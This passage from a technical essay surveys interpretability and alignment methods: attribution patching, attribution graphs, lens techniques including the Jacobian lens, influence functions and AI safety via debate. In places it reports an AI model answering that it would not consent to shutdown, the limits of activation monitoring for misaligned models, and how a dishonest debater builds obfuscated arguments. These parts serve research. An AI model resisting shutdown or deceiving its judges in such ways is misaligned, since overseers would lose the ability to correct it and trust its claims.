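In 2024, János Kramár and his colleagues corrected both problems with AtP*, a version of attribution patching that recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after them. To deal with cancellation, it repeats the backward pass with a different layer's contribution blocked each time, then averages the absolute values of the estimates. On the same models, AtP* beat plain attribution patching, which beat the other shortcuts they tried. The same year, Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov averaged the gradient at several points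 between the two runs, which is integrated gradients with the second run as the baseline. In the tiger example, this recovers the full −10.

By the tests used here, the corrected versions are a maturation of attribution patching, because researchers compared them with the original on equal terms. Attribution patching itself changed the old formula very little, but it changed the claim attached to it. Its estimates predict the result of a specific experiment that anyone with access to the model can run, whereas nobody could check whether a saliency map showed what mattered.

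### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic used gradients to draw diagrams of a model's reasoning on single prompts. They trained a replacement for part of the model, built from sparse features like those of an SAE, and added a correction so that it gave the same output as the original on the prompt. They also held the attention weights fixed, so that each feature's contribution to a later feature is its activation times a constant, which a backward pass computes. An *attribution graph* shows the strongest of these contributions as arrows leading from the words of the prompt to the answer.

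For example, when the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin", and the graph contained a group of features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer. When they replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Other graphs showed the model choosing a rhyme before it wrote the line.

Attribution graphs avoid the problem of flat gradients, because every path between features in the replacement model is linear. But a graph can still be wrong about the original model, because it describes the replacement, which may reach the same output in a different way. It also doesn't explain why an attention head attended to one word and not another, since the method holds attention fixed. The correction term can hide a large part of the computation as well.

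The researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured only a small part of the mechanism. They judged this informally, so the figure is rough, but reporting it was unusually frank for a new method. At that rate, someone who needs to explain one particular output, such as a harmful one, will probably not get a usable graph.

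### Three lenses

Another line of work began with a much simpler idea, the *logit lens*, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A transformer keeps a list of activations, the *residual stream*, for each word or word fragment, and every layer adds to its values. After the last layer, a fixed table called the unembedding turns the list into a score for each possible next word. The logit lens also applies this table to the middle layers, which shows what the model would output if it stopped there.

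The logit lens assumes that a concept is stored in the same direction in the middle of the network as at the end. Suppose the final table maps the first of two activations to "ant" and the second to "spider", but a middle layer stores "spider" in the first, and later layers move it to the second. The logit lens then misreads the middle layer's (1, 0) as "ant". According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails altogether on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. The *tuned lens*, published in 2023 by Nora Belrose and colleagues, trains a correction for each layer so that its readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible.

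In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of gradients that gives the rate at which each of several outputs changes with each of several inputs. In the ant and spider example, it would record that a small increase in the middle layer's first activation raises the final layer's second, so the lens would correctly output "spider". For layer *ℓ*, the lens uses the average

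*J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]*

where *h_ℓ* is the residual stream at that layer and *h_final* is the stream at the end, for the same word or any later one. The average runs over word positions in 1,000 passages of ordinary text. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by *J* and apply the unembedding, which gives a ranked list of words.

A saliency map uses one gradient at one input to estimate which parts of that input affected the output. The J-lens averages over many inputs to show what an activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging reduces the problem of flatness. If the evidence for stripes is spread evenly between 0 and 3 across many pictures, the average gradient for stripes is 10/3, although it is zero for the picture with *x₁* = 3. But the average is less accurate for individual cases, since a little more evidence of stripes would not raise that picture's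 score.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) instead computed a separate table for each prompt, which reproduces the prediction for that prompt almost exactly but gives little information about any other. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* also describes an intermediate version that sorts activations into eight groups and averages each group separately. Gurnee and colleagues credit the idea of averaging Jacobians to an earlier study of factual relations by Evan Hernandez and colleagues, and present the J-lens as a refinement of the logit lens.

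A comparison of the Jacobian lens (J-lens), logit lens and tuned lens on the same model used six kinds of prompt where the model has to work out a concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer. The J-lens found the concept most often on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens did worst. On one prompt, the tuned lens gave the final answer, "red", from the middle layers onward, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

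In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda explains why the J-lens stays closer than the tuned lens to what is already in the model's activations. The tuned lens learns what usually follows from a given thought, such as one about basketball, so it includes conclusions the model hasn't reached yet. The J-lens uses gradients, which measure the effect of changes too small to set off further reasoning. For the same reason, it is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next word, so a comparison scored on next-word prediction would favor the other two.

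### Exchanging a spider for an ant

Each word in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, a direction in the layer's activations that on average makes the model more likely to say that word. Gurnee and colleagues used these vectors to intervene on the model's activations. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When they swapped how strongly the activations pointed along the "spider" and "ant" vectors and changed nothing else, the model answered 6.

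Across 50 questions of this kind, the exchange produced the matching new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Vectors from the other two lenses succeeded substantially less often. To check whether the spider vector worked only because it resembled the vector for 8, the answers were also exchanged directly, and the layers where each exchange took effect were compared. The animal exchanges took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent, as expected if the model identifies the animal before it counts the legs.

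The J-lens captures little of what a model stores about a concept. The researchers made a vector for each concept by averaging activations, then found the combination of 16 J-lens vectors that best matched it. This combination, which they call the J-space component, accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the concept vector's variance (its squared length). They then told the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and tried to change its answer to a different item by swapping parts of the two items' vectors. Swapping the J-space components put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the rest of the vectors.

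That striking contrast comes partly from the test's design. The J-space component has 6 or 7 percent of the squared length, and so about a quarter of the length, but the researchers rescaled every change to the same size. The test therefore shows that the J-space directions are far more effective at equal strength, but not that the small component accounts for the whole effect at its natural size. In a further experiment, the researchers held the J-space amounts at their original values, and the remainder then had no effect on the answers. This suggests that the remainder had been influencing the answers by changing the J-space amounts.

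The part of the model's activations that the Jacobian lens can't read also affects its output. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the part that the lens can read. The model then named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so routine processing evidently doesn't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehavior practiced often enough might also bypass the J-space, so they don't claim that monitoring it is enough to catch a misaligned model.

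### Replications and a counterexample

Anthropic invited Nanda's review and gave him an advance draft, but he and two junior researchers ran their own tests on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He considers the core claims replicated. Prompts about translation and misspelled words worked, the experiment on naming an item gave a weak effect, and the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. He thinks the failures could be due to mistakes by his team or to the model being less capable.

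On two-step questions, swapping the answers always worked better than swapping the intermediate concepts. One would expect this if France and Paris have similar vectors and the model never takes the first step. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy. Even with his result, the strongest evidence for hidden steps still comes mainly from Anthropic's own models.

He also points to a test in the original paper where the average covers only the effect on the current word, not on later ones. This restricted version of the J-lens is only slightly better than the logit lens on the main measures, so most of the J-lens's measured advantage comes from looking at what the model might say later. Still, the paper describes even the restricted version as easier to read in earlier layers.

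Other groups soon tried the lens on more models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested it on 19 models with 410 million to 14 billion weights. It added one word's vector to the activations and compared the resulting changes in all other words' scores with those the gradients predicted. The rank correlation averaged 0.70, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 when the words were shuffled. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) found that removing lens directions from a Gemma 3 model interfered with matching entities to their roles more than removing the same number of random directions did.

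*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a decision that didn't pass through the J-space. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B accepted a claim 46.7 percent of the time, and replacing its full activations with those from a contrasting case reduced that rate to zero. Replacing only the J-space component left the rate between 45 and 46.7 percent, even with 200 vectors, while replacing everything else reduced it to zero again. The Jacobian lens showed only words such as "but" and "instead" at the relevant point, so someone relying on it would have learned almost nothing about the decision.

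The lens can also give an empty readout when the content is present. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times. The lens failed to give useful readouts with the usual target, the end of the last loop. Measuring the effect on the end of each loop instead showed that, in one of the models, the content was present from the second loop onward.

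### Whether an intervention answers the 2018 objection

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) objected that some saliency maps would look much the same if the network had learned nothing. This objection never applied to the plain gradient, which attribution patching and the J-lens use. Checking a gradient against an intervention gives further evidence that it reflects what the network learned, because a map that didn't depend on the weights couldn't predict effects that do.

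The random-model control is still necessary when a gradient agrees with an intervention. A gradient approximates whatever network it comes from, so it would also predict the effect of a small push in an untrained network. The correlation of 0.70 therefore shows that averaged gradients describe these models reasonably well, but not that the directions stand for concepts. The spider experiment is better evidence for that, because an untrained network hasn't learned how many legs an ant has, and exchanging vectors couldn't make it answer 6 for the right reason. Claims about the lens's own geometry, such as which layers resemble each other, might also hold in an untrained network, so they need a random network for comparison.

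The control matters most for a newer variant, the *R-lens* of Blank and colleagues. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that the R-lens replaces parts of the ordinary gradient with rules from relevance propagation, a family of saliency methods from the 2010s. Guided backpropagation also altered the gradient during the backward pass, which is why it failed. The R-lens uses different rules and may well pass the control, but the plain gradient's good record doesn't show that it will.

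Interventions are also a poor check on what a gradient misses, because researchers usually patch only the components that the gradient ranks highest. This exposes false positives but not important components that the gradient scored at zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore added a step to AtP* that patches a random sample of the rejected components and calculates how large an effect the gradient could have missed among them. Anyone who uses gradients to argue that a model has no hidden mechanism of some kind needs a step like this.

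## Influence functions, returned as training data attribution

The direct way to find out whether a training example affected a model's output is to remove the example, retrain the model and see what changes. Doing this for a million examples would take a million training runs. An *influence function* instead uses gradients from a single trained model to estimate the effect of each removal. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s. Machine learning researchers adopted them in 2017 but began to lose confidence in them in 2020. Influence functions have since returned as one of several methods for *training data attribution*.

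### The formula, worked by hand

Training looks for the weights *θ* that minimize the average loss over *n* examples. At the minimum, the gradients of the separate examples cancel out. If one example, *z*, gets a little extra weight, *ε*, they no longer cancel, and the model's weights must shift until they do. The size of the shift depends on how fast the average gradient changes as the weights change. The *Hessian*, *H*, is a table of second derivatives that holds these rates. The gradients cancel again, approximately, when *H Δθ = −ε∇L(z)*, so

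*Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z)*

Removing the example amounts to setting *ε = −1/n*. Multiplying the shift by the gradient at a test example gives the estimated change in the loss there:

*change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test) · H⁻¹∇L(z)*

Suppose a model with one weight fits the line *y = θx* to the points (1, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 7), and the loss is half the squared error. The best slope is the sum of *xy* divided by the sum of *x²*, which is 20/10 = 2. The first three points lie on a line with slope 1, so removing the last point and refitting changes the slope by −1.

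The influence function needs no refitting. The gradient at the last point is −*x*(*y* − *θx*) = −2 × (7 − 4) = −6, and the Hessian is the average of *x²*, or 2.5. The estimated change in slope is therefore ¼ × (−6)/2.5 = −0.6. For a test point at (1, 1), the gradient is 1, so the estimated change in loss there is also −0.6. The loss actually falls by 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.

The estimate correctly shows that the last point harms this prediction, but it understates the change in slope because it uses the Hessian of all four points, and the last point contributes 40 percent of that Hessian. If each of the other points appeared 100 times, the last point would contribute less than 1 percent, and the estimated change in slope would be within 1 percent of the true one.

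### From robust statistics to neural networks

Frank Hampel described the "influence curve" in 1974 as a way to measure how much a single observation can change a statistical estimate. In 1977 Dennis Cook published a measure, now called Cook's distance, of how much a fitted regression changes when one observation is left out. Statisticians never abandoned these tools, and Cook's distance is still a routine check on a regression. However, they used them on small problems, such as a 1980 study by Cook and Sanford Weisberg with 24 observations and 10 parameters.

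Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method to neural networks under its old name and credited the statisticians. The main obstacle was the Hessian, which has a row and a column for every weight, so it is far too large to invert for a big network. They avoided writing it out by iteratively approximating the product of *H⁻¹* and the test example's gradient, then took the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient. The slow step therefore runs once per test example rather than once per training example.

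Koh and Liang demonstrated the method on a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital. The training data included 24 children, three of whom had returned. They deleted 20 of the children who had not, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. Inspecting the model's weights did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. For one misclassified child, the influence function ranked the four children left in the training data highest, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient.

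Koh and Liang also compared their estimates with actual retraining. The two matched closely on a linear classifier of handwritten digits. The theory assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss. Neural networks violate this assumption, but the correlation was still 0.86 on a small convolutional network with only 2,616 weights. That comparison covered the 100 examples with the highest estimated influence on one test image.

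### Failures on deeper networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi repeated the comparison on larger networks. They ranked training examples by estimated influence and by the effect of removing each one and training further, then calculated the correlation between the rankings. On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 for the small network Koh and Liang had used and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network.

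The estimates also depended on several other conditions:

- Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, the small network's correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.35.
- In a network for classifying iris flowers, widening the layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.
- For LeNet, an early convolutional network, the correlation was 0.51 for the test image with the highest loss but 0.29 for one with a typical loss.
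- Estimates for the most influential examples were much better than estimates for examples with little influence.

The pattern had exceptions. On small color photographs, the influence estimates were reasonably good for most networks, and for some they were better without weight decay. But on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations for ResNet-50 were below 0.15.

The ImageNet result may reflect a flawed test as much as a flawed method. Removing one photograph from 1.2 million should hardly change a network. When Basu and colleagues trained the network a little longer on all the photographs, the loss on one test image changed by 0.679. They acknowledged that such changes could obscure the effect of removing one photograph, and suggested removing groups of examples instead. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues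 considered the reason for the fragility still unclear and re-examined how researchers validate the estimates.

### The question that influence functions answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch with retraining into five parts. Three of them are differences between questions:

1. Retraining starts from random weights, whereas an influence function starts from the trained ones. A large network has many equally good solutions, and a new run may reach a different one.
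2. Researchers usually add a constant, *λ*, to the diagonal of the Hessian so that they can invert it. This "damping" has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the trained weights.
3. Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Further training without the example therefore changes the network mostly because it has trained for longer.

The other two parts are ordinary errors. The formula treats a curved response as a straight line, and the step-by-step method only approximates *H⁻¹*. The first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch in every network that Bae and colleagues tested, from simple classifiers to a small language model.

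They then wrote down the question that remains once the first three differences are part of it. It asks for the weights that minimize

*(1/n) Σ D(new outputs, current outputs) − (1/n) L(z) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²*

Here *θˢ* stands for the trained weights, and *D* is a Bregman divergence, a distance measure that depends on the type of loss. The first term keeps the model's outputs on the training data as they are, the second makes the model do worse on example *z*, and the third keeps the weights close to where they were. Bae and colleagues named the solution the *proximal Bregman response function*, or PBRF. In the regression with four points and no damping, the PBRF gives a slope of 1, the same as refitting. In a neural network, the PBRF and refitting can give very different results.

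Influence estimates for a simple network trained on digits had a rank correlation of 0.01 with retraining from scratch, 0.35 with retraining from the trained weights, and 0.99 with the PBRF. For a network with 20 layers, the correlations were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76. Each comparison removed only 20 examples, so the low correlations are imprecise. The examples were also chosen at random, which may be one reason the estimates matched retraining less well than in 2020, when Basu and colleagues tested the most influential examples.

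A skeptic could object that this redefines the problem until the method solves it, a habit that Lipton and Steinhardt criticized in machine learning generally. The objection is weakest for the third difference, since nobody asking about an example's influence wants to measure the effect of longer training. It is stronger for the first, because whether a model would have produced a passage without ever seeing a certain book is a question about a different training run, which the PBRF doesn't describe. Bae and colleagues reply that many uses, such as finding mislabeled examples, don't need an exact prediction of retraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the original form works poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a reformulation with more realistic assumptions.

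### Language models with 52 billion weights

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million weights. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied them to four of Anthropic's language models, which had from 810 million to 52 billion weights.

They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. EK-FAC replaces these with two tables of a million entries each, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs do. Inverting both takes little compute. The tables also give a million directions in the space of weights, and EK-FAC remeasures the curvature along each one, which corrects some of the error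 from replacing the trillion entries with two tables.

The other step that required a lot of compute was calculating gradients for the training text. Doing this for the whole training set would take as much compute as training the model, so Grosse and colleagues searched only a sample, usually at least 10 million passages. They also compressed the test gradients so they could keep many in memory and compare each passage with all of them at once.

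In one case, an AI assistant answered that it did not consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential training passages shared short phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For the largest model, the top passage came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. The method was the same for both models, so the more abstract connection found for the largest model reflects a difference between the models.

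No single passage had much influence on the answer. An influence of 0.1 means that one more copy of a passage would raise the probability of the whole answer by about 10 percent, and values above that were rare. The novel alone therefore did not teach the model to resist shutdown. The analysis also covered models that had not yet been trained as assistants and were smaller than the model that gave the answer.

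Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the PBRF on small networks and on the 810-million-weight model. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older step-by-step method and orders of magnitude faster when they studied several outputs. That counts as maturation, and it makes a previously impractical analysis possible. But EK-FAC did not address the original failure, which was a poor match with retraining. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how well the PBRF captures what happens in training, and expect the method to miss large reorganizations inside a network.

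### A wider name and a negative result

"Training data attribution" is a new term for a family of methods that includes influence functions. The family also covers retraining the model on many subsets of the data, comparing gradients saved during training, and searching for training examples with activations similar to those for the output. Most papers on influence functions still use the old name for that method, and nobody has presented the 1974 idea as new, so this is not a case of repackaging.

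Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argued in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed badly compared with other training data attribution methods. They added harmful examples to the data for fine-tuning, a short further round of training, and tested whether each method would trace a model's harmful answers to those examples. On Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, influence functions ranked a harmful example as the most influential at least 92 percent of the time when such examples made up half the data. When harmful examples made up 8 percent of the data, the success rate fell to between 0.1 and 7.3 percent, while comparing activations succeeded 97.7 percent of the time.

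One of three explanations Li and colleagues gave was that damping can overwhelm the Hessian when only a few directions have much curvature. Multiplying by the inverse of the damped Hessian then does little more than divide by a constant, and the formula reduces to a dot product of two gradients. Their results fit this, since methods with and without the Hessian scored about the same. They also found that estimates were unstable as fine-tuning went on.

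Their third explanation, which they consider the most fundamental, is that changes in weights do not track changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmful or harmless examples moved Llama 2's weights by the same distance, 0.13, but attacks succeeded 91 percent of the time after harmful fine-tuning and 0.5 percent after harmless fine-tuning. This argument is weaker than it appears because the influence formula multiplies the shift in weights by the gradient of the output, so shifts of equal length can have opposite effects if their directions differ.

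Li and colleagues also did not test EK-FAC, which had beaten the plain dot product in the earlier study. They assumed that the most influential examples are those of the same kind as the output, but an example can resemble an output without having caused it, and removing one of 50 near-identical examples may change nothing. Part of the study didn't depend on this assumption, because they retrained models on the examples that each method selected. On two of three datasets, the examples with similar activations produced better models.

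### Checking estimates against retraining

Nobody has an independent list of the features in a language model, so tests of sparse autoencoders must rely on indirect measures. Training data attribution makes predictions that researchers can check by changing the data and training again. The usual check since 2023 is the *linear datamodeling score*, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced. It follows the advice to remove groups of examples:

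1. Choose random subsets of the training data, *S₁* to *S_M*. *LoRIF* (2026), for instance, uses 100 subsets, each containing half the data.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record its output on a test example.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores, *τᵢ*, of the examples it contains.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the sums and the recorded outputs.

*score = rank correlation of Σ τᵢ (over i in S) with the output after training on S*

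Larger groups matter especially in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. According to *RL-IF* (2026), removing a single record usually has a negligible effect, while results vary a lot by chance from run to run. Its experiments removed groups of 4,096 records instead. Its version of influence functions predicted the results for two simulated robots substantially better than TracIn, a method that compares gradients during training.

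Two recent methods address the old mismatch by following the training run instead of assuming it ended at a minimum. SOURCE (2024), from Bae and others, divides the run into stages and applies an influence-style approximation to each. MAGIC (2025), by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, works backward through every training step to calculate the derivative of the final output with respect to each example's weight. Influence functions were meant to estimate this derivative, but MAGIC calculates it without the inverse Hessian. Ilyas and Engstrom reported near-optimal predictions of the results of retraining, in settings where earlier methods' predictions often correlated only weakly with those results.

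*Bergson* (2026), an open-source library, provides an outside check. Its developers fine-tuned GPT-2, retrained it 400 times on different subsets of the data, and scored several methods on 50 test passages. Their scores for MAGIC, SOURCE and EK-FAC were comparable to the published ones. MAGIC therefore counts as a maturation on the test that influence functions had failed. However, it works only on models whose full training run can be replayed, and it repeats the backward pass for each output, whereas EK-FAC needs only the final weights and the data.

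Retraining is an imperfect standard because two runs on the same data give different models. If this randomness caused as much variance in the results as changing the data does, even a perfect method would have a correlation of only 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the results of single runs. Averaging four runs for each subset would raise this to about 0.89. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for this noise, which makes it possible to tell a poor method from a noisy test. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) adds that, because of the noise, better agreement with retraining does not guarantee that a method will find more of the relevant documents.

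The score also assumes that the effects of examples are additive. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a counterexample with four groups of data, where the model succeeds only if it was trained on group 1 or 2 and also on group 3 or 4. Removing any one group from the full data has no effect, but removing groups 1 and 2 together makes the model fail. No list of separate scores can represent this. One alternative is to score whole sets. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) does this by measuring how much less certain the model's prediction becomes without the set. For single examples, this measure agrees with the classical influence scores.

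The linear datamodeling score still can't be computed for the largest models, because nobody can afford to train one hundreds of times. *LoRIF* instead uses the *tail-patch score*, which measures how much more probable the output becomes after one more training step on the examples that a method ranks highest. The two scores were correlated across most methods. The exception was comparing activations, the method that had done best in the tests by Li and colleagues. A substitute that works for gradient methods may therefore mislead researchers who compare them with other kinds of method. The case for using influence functions on a model with 52 billion weights still depends on results from much smaller models.

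## AI safety via debate, revived with a changed protocol

Debate is a way of training AI systems on questions that their supervisors can't answer or check alone. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides which one wins. OpenAI researchers proposed it in 2018, but a theoretical flaw and disappointing studies with human judges lowered expectations over the next four years. Researchers have since changed the rules and kept the name, so a result about one version of debate may not apply to the others.

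### The game and its older mathematics

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a limit of human feedback. People can train a robot to do a backflip they couldn't do themselves because they can recognize a good one, but they may miss a flaw in an answer to a hard question. In debate, a second system is rewarded for winning the argument, so it has an incentive to point out the flaw. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

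Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are six. The judge can add and can tell whether a single number is prime, but has no time to check all sixteen. So Alice must say how many primes are in each half. She says four for 1 to 8, which is true, and three for 9 to 16, which is one too many. Bob picks the second half, Alice splits it again, and Bob keeps picking the part with the false count. After four splits, Alice is left claiming that a single number, such as 15, is prime, and the judge can see that it isn't. With a million numbers, the game would need about twenty splits.

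Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require, to describe how far this can go. A judge with limited time can solve one class of problems alone, and a larger class, as far as anyone knows, by checking a proof that someone else supplies. Each further round of argument adds another layer:

*∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)*

Alice has a winning strategy in a debate over question *q* if she has an opening statement, *x₀*, such that whatever Bob replies, *x₁*, she has an answer, *x₂*, and so on until the judge, *H*, accepts her side. With enough rounds, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. One such problem is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

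The mathematics behind debate dates to 1981, when Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer published the underlying result in other terms. In the 1980s, theorists also developed interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover, and in 1997 Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied competing provers. Irving and colleagues derived their theorem from a textbook result in a few lines and called it an analogy, so they did not present old mathematics as new. Their contribution was to propose the game as a way to train AI.

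*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that for a class of problems closely related to PSPACE, the number of bits of the debate a judge must inspect grows only logarithmically with the question's length. But the debaters in the 2018 theorem have unlimited computing power. Bob, for example, must be able to count the primes himself to always pick the right half.

### The digit experiment

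The 2018 paper reported one experiment, in which the judge was a small neural network trained to recognize handwritten digits from a few pixels. Given random pixels, it got 59.4 percent right with six and 48.2 percent with four. In the debate, two programs that could see the whole image each claimed a digit, one true and one false, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits it scored higher, and was right for 88.9 percent of images with six pixels and 85.2 percent with four.

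Some of that gain came from making the liar commit to one false digit in advance. When the liar could win with any wrong digit, so that the judge again chose among all ten, the figures fell to 74.4 and 59.7 percent, still better than with random pixels. The debaters were search programs that tried thousands of continuations on the judge, and neither could misreport a pixel. The experiment therefore showed that debaters who know more than the judge can inform it, but did not test whether debaters who reason better than the judge can do the same.

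### One flaw in a thousand steps

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano found ways to stop several tricks, such as a dishonest debater making an ambiguous statement and later choosing whichever meaning was convenient. They countered this one by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater who didn't know how the argument had continued.

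They found no remedy for what they called *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob found the right answer by another route, so he is sure hers is false. To win, he must pick the half of the argument that contains the error, then the correct half of that, ten times in all. He can only guess, so he finds the error in about one debate out of 1,024. In the others, the judge checks a correct step and sides with Alice. An honest argument of the same length looks almost identical to the judge, except that the step the judge checks is correct every time.

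The number RSA-2048 shows how both debaters can know that a flaw exists without being able to find it. A quick test proves that the number has smaller factors but doesn't reveal them. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factor below some number *X* and none above it. To say which claim is false, the honest debater would need to know something about the factors, which nobody has found. Barnes and Christiano thought judges could learn to distrust this particular argument, but the dishonest arguments in their physics examples were harder to tell from honest ones.

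Barnes and Christiano also described how to construct such arguments. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that it supports the answer. After many repetitions, the argument probably rests on some false subclaims, and the debater doesn't know which ones. They concluded that debaters with limited computing power could establish little more through debate than by writing out the whole argument for someone to check.

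### Writing out the whole argument

*Doubly-efficient debate*, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2023, works within that limit. Alice writes out all 1,024 steps in a form a person could check. Bob goes through them and points to the wrong one, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with exponentially more.

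The disadvantage is the length of the written argument. An AI system may reach its answer through a short calculation that no person can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person can check may be far too long for the system to produce. For a large computer program, Alice would have to document every part well enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

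### The prover and the estimator

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to splitting arguments into parts but gave the debaters different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for which of them are true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low or too high.
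4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge.

In each round, Alice gains if she correctly predicted the direction of Bob's error and loses if she did not. The error is the difference between Bob's estimate and the value implied by his next estimates or, in the last round, the human judgment.

Suppose Alice's claim needs ten subclaims to be true, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can answer that exactly one is false, so her claim fails, and give each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true. In a simplified game where the judge settles the chosen subclaim at once, Alice might pick one at random and say that 90 percent is too low. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1, and otherwise she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

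*0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0*

Alice can gain an advantage only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is. Bob had to find the flaw in the original game, but in the changed protocol he only has to be realistic about his uncertainty.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can keep her from gaining much by lying, on average over many questions, with a limited multiple of her computing power. The proof constructs this Bob using the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so it shows that he exists, but training would still have to find him. The bound on his size also includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten.

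An honest Alice needs one further condition, *stability*. If each subclaim has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must satisfy

*P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρε*

for a fairly small number *ρ*. Suppose 60 of 90 studies show that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority do. It would take 15 errors to destroy the majority. If 15 of the 60, chosen at random, are wrong, each has a one-in-four chance of error and the conclusion is certain to change, so *ρ* is 4. In the argument with ten necessary subclaims, a single error in a random place gives each a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is 10.

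Without stability, Bob could defeat a correct argument by slightly lowering his probabilities for many subclaims. The protocol therefore rejects some true conclusions when Alice can support them only with unstable arguments. It still protects against false conclusions, because Bob's guarantee doesn't require stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the stability requirement natural for evidence that depends on imprecise human judgment. It suits mathematical proofs poorly, because one wrong step can invalidate a whole proof. They suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims.

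The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error. Although the title refers to avoiding obfuscation, Brown-Cohen and colleagues now say that they mitigate it.

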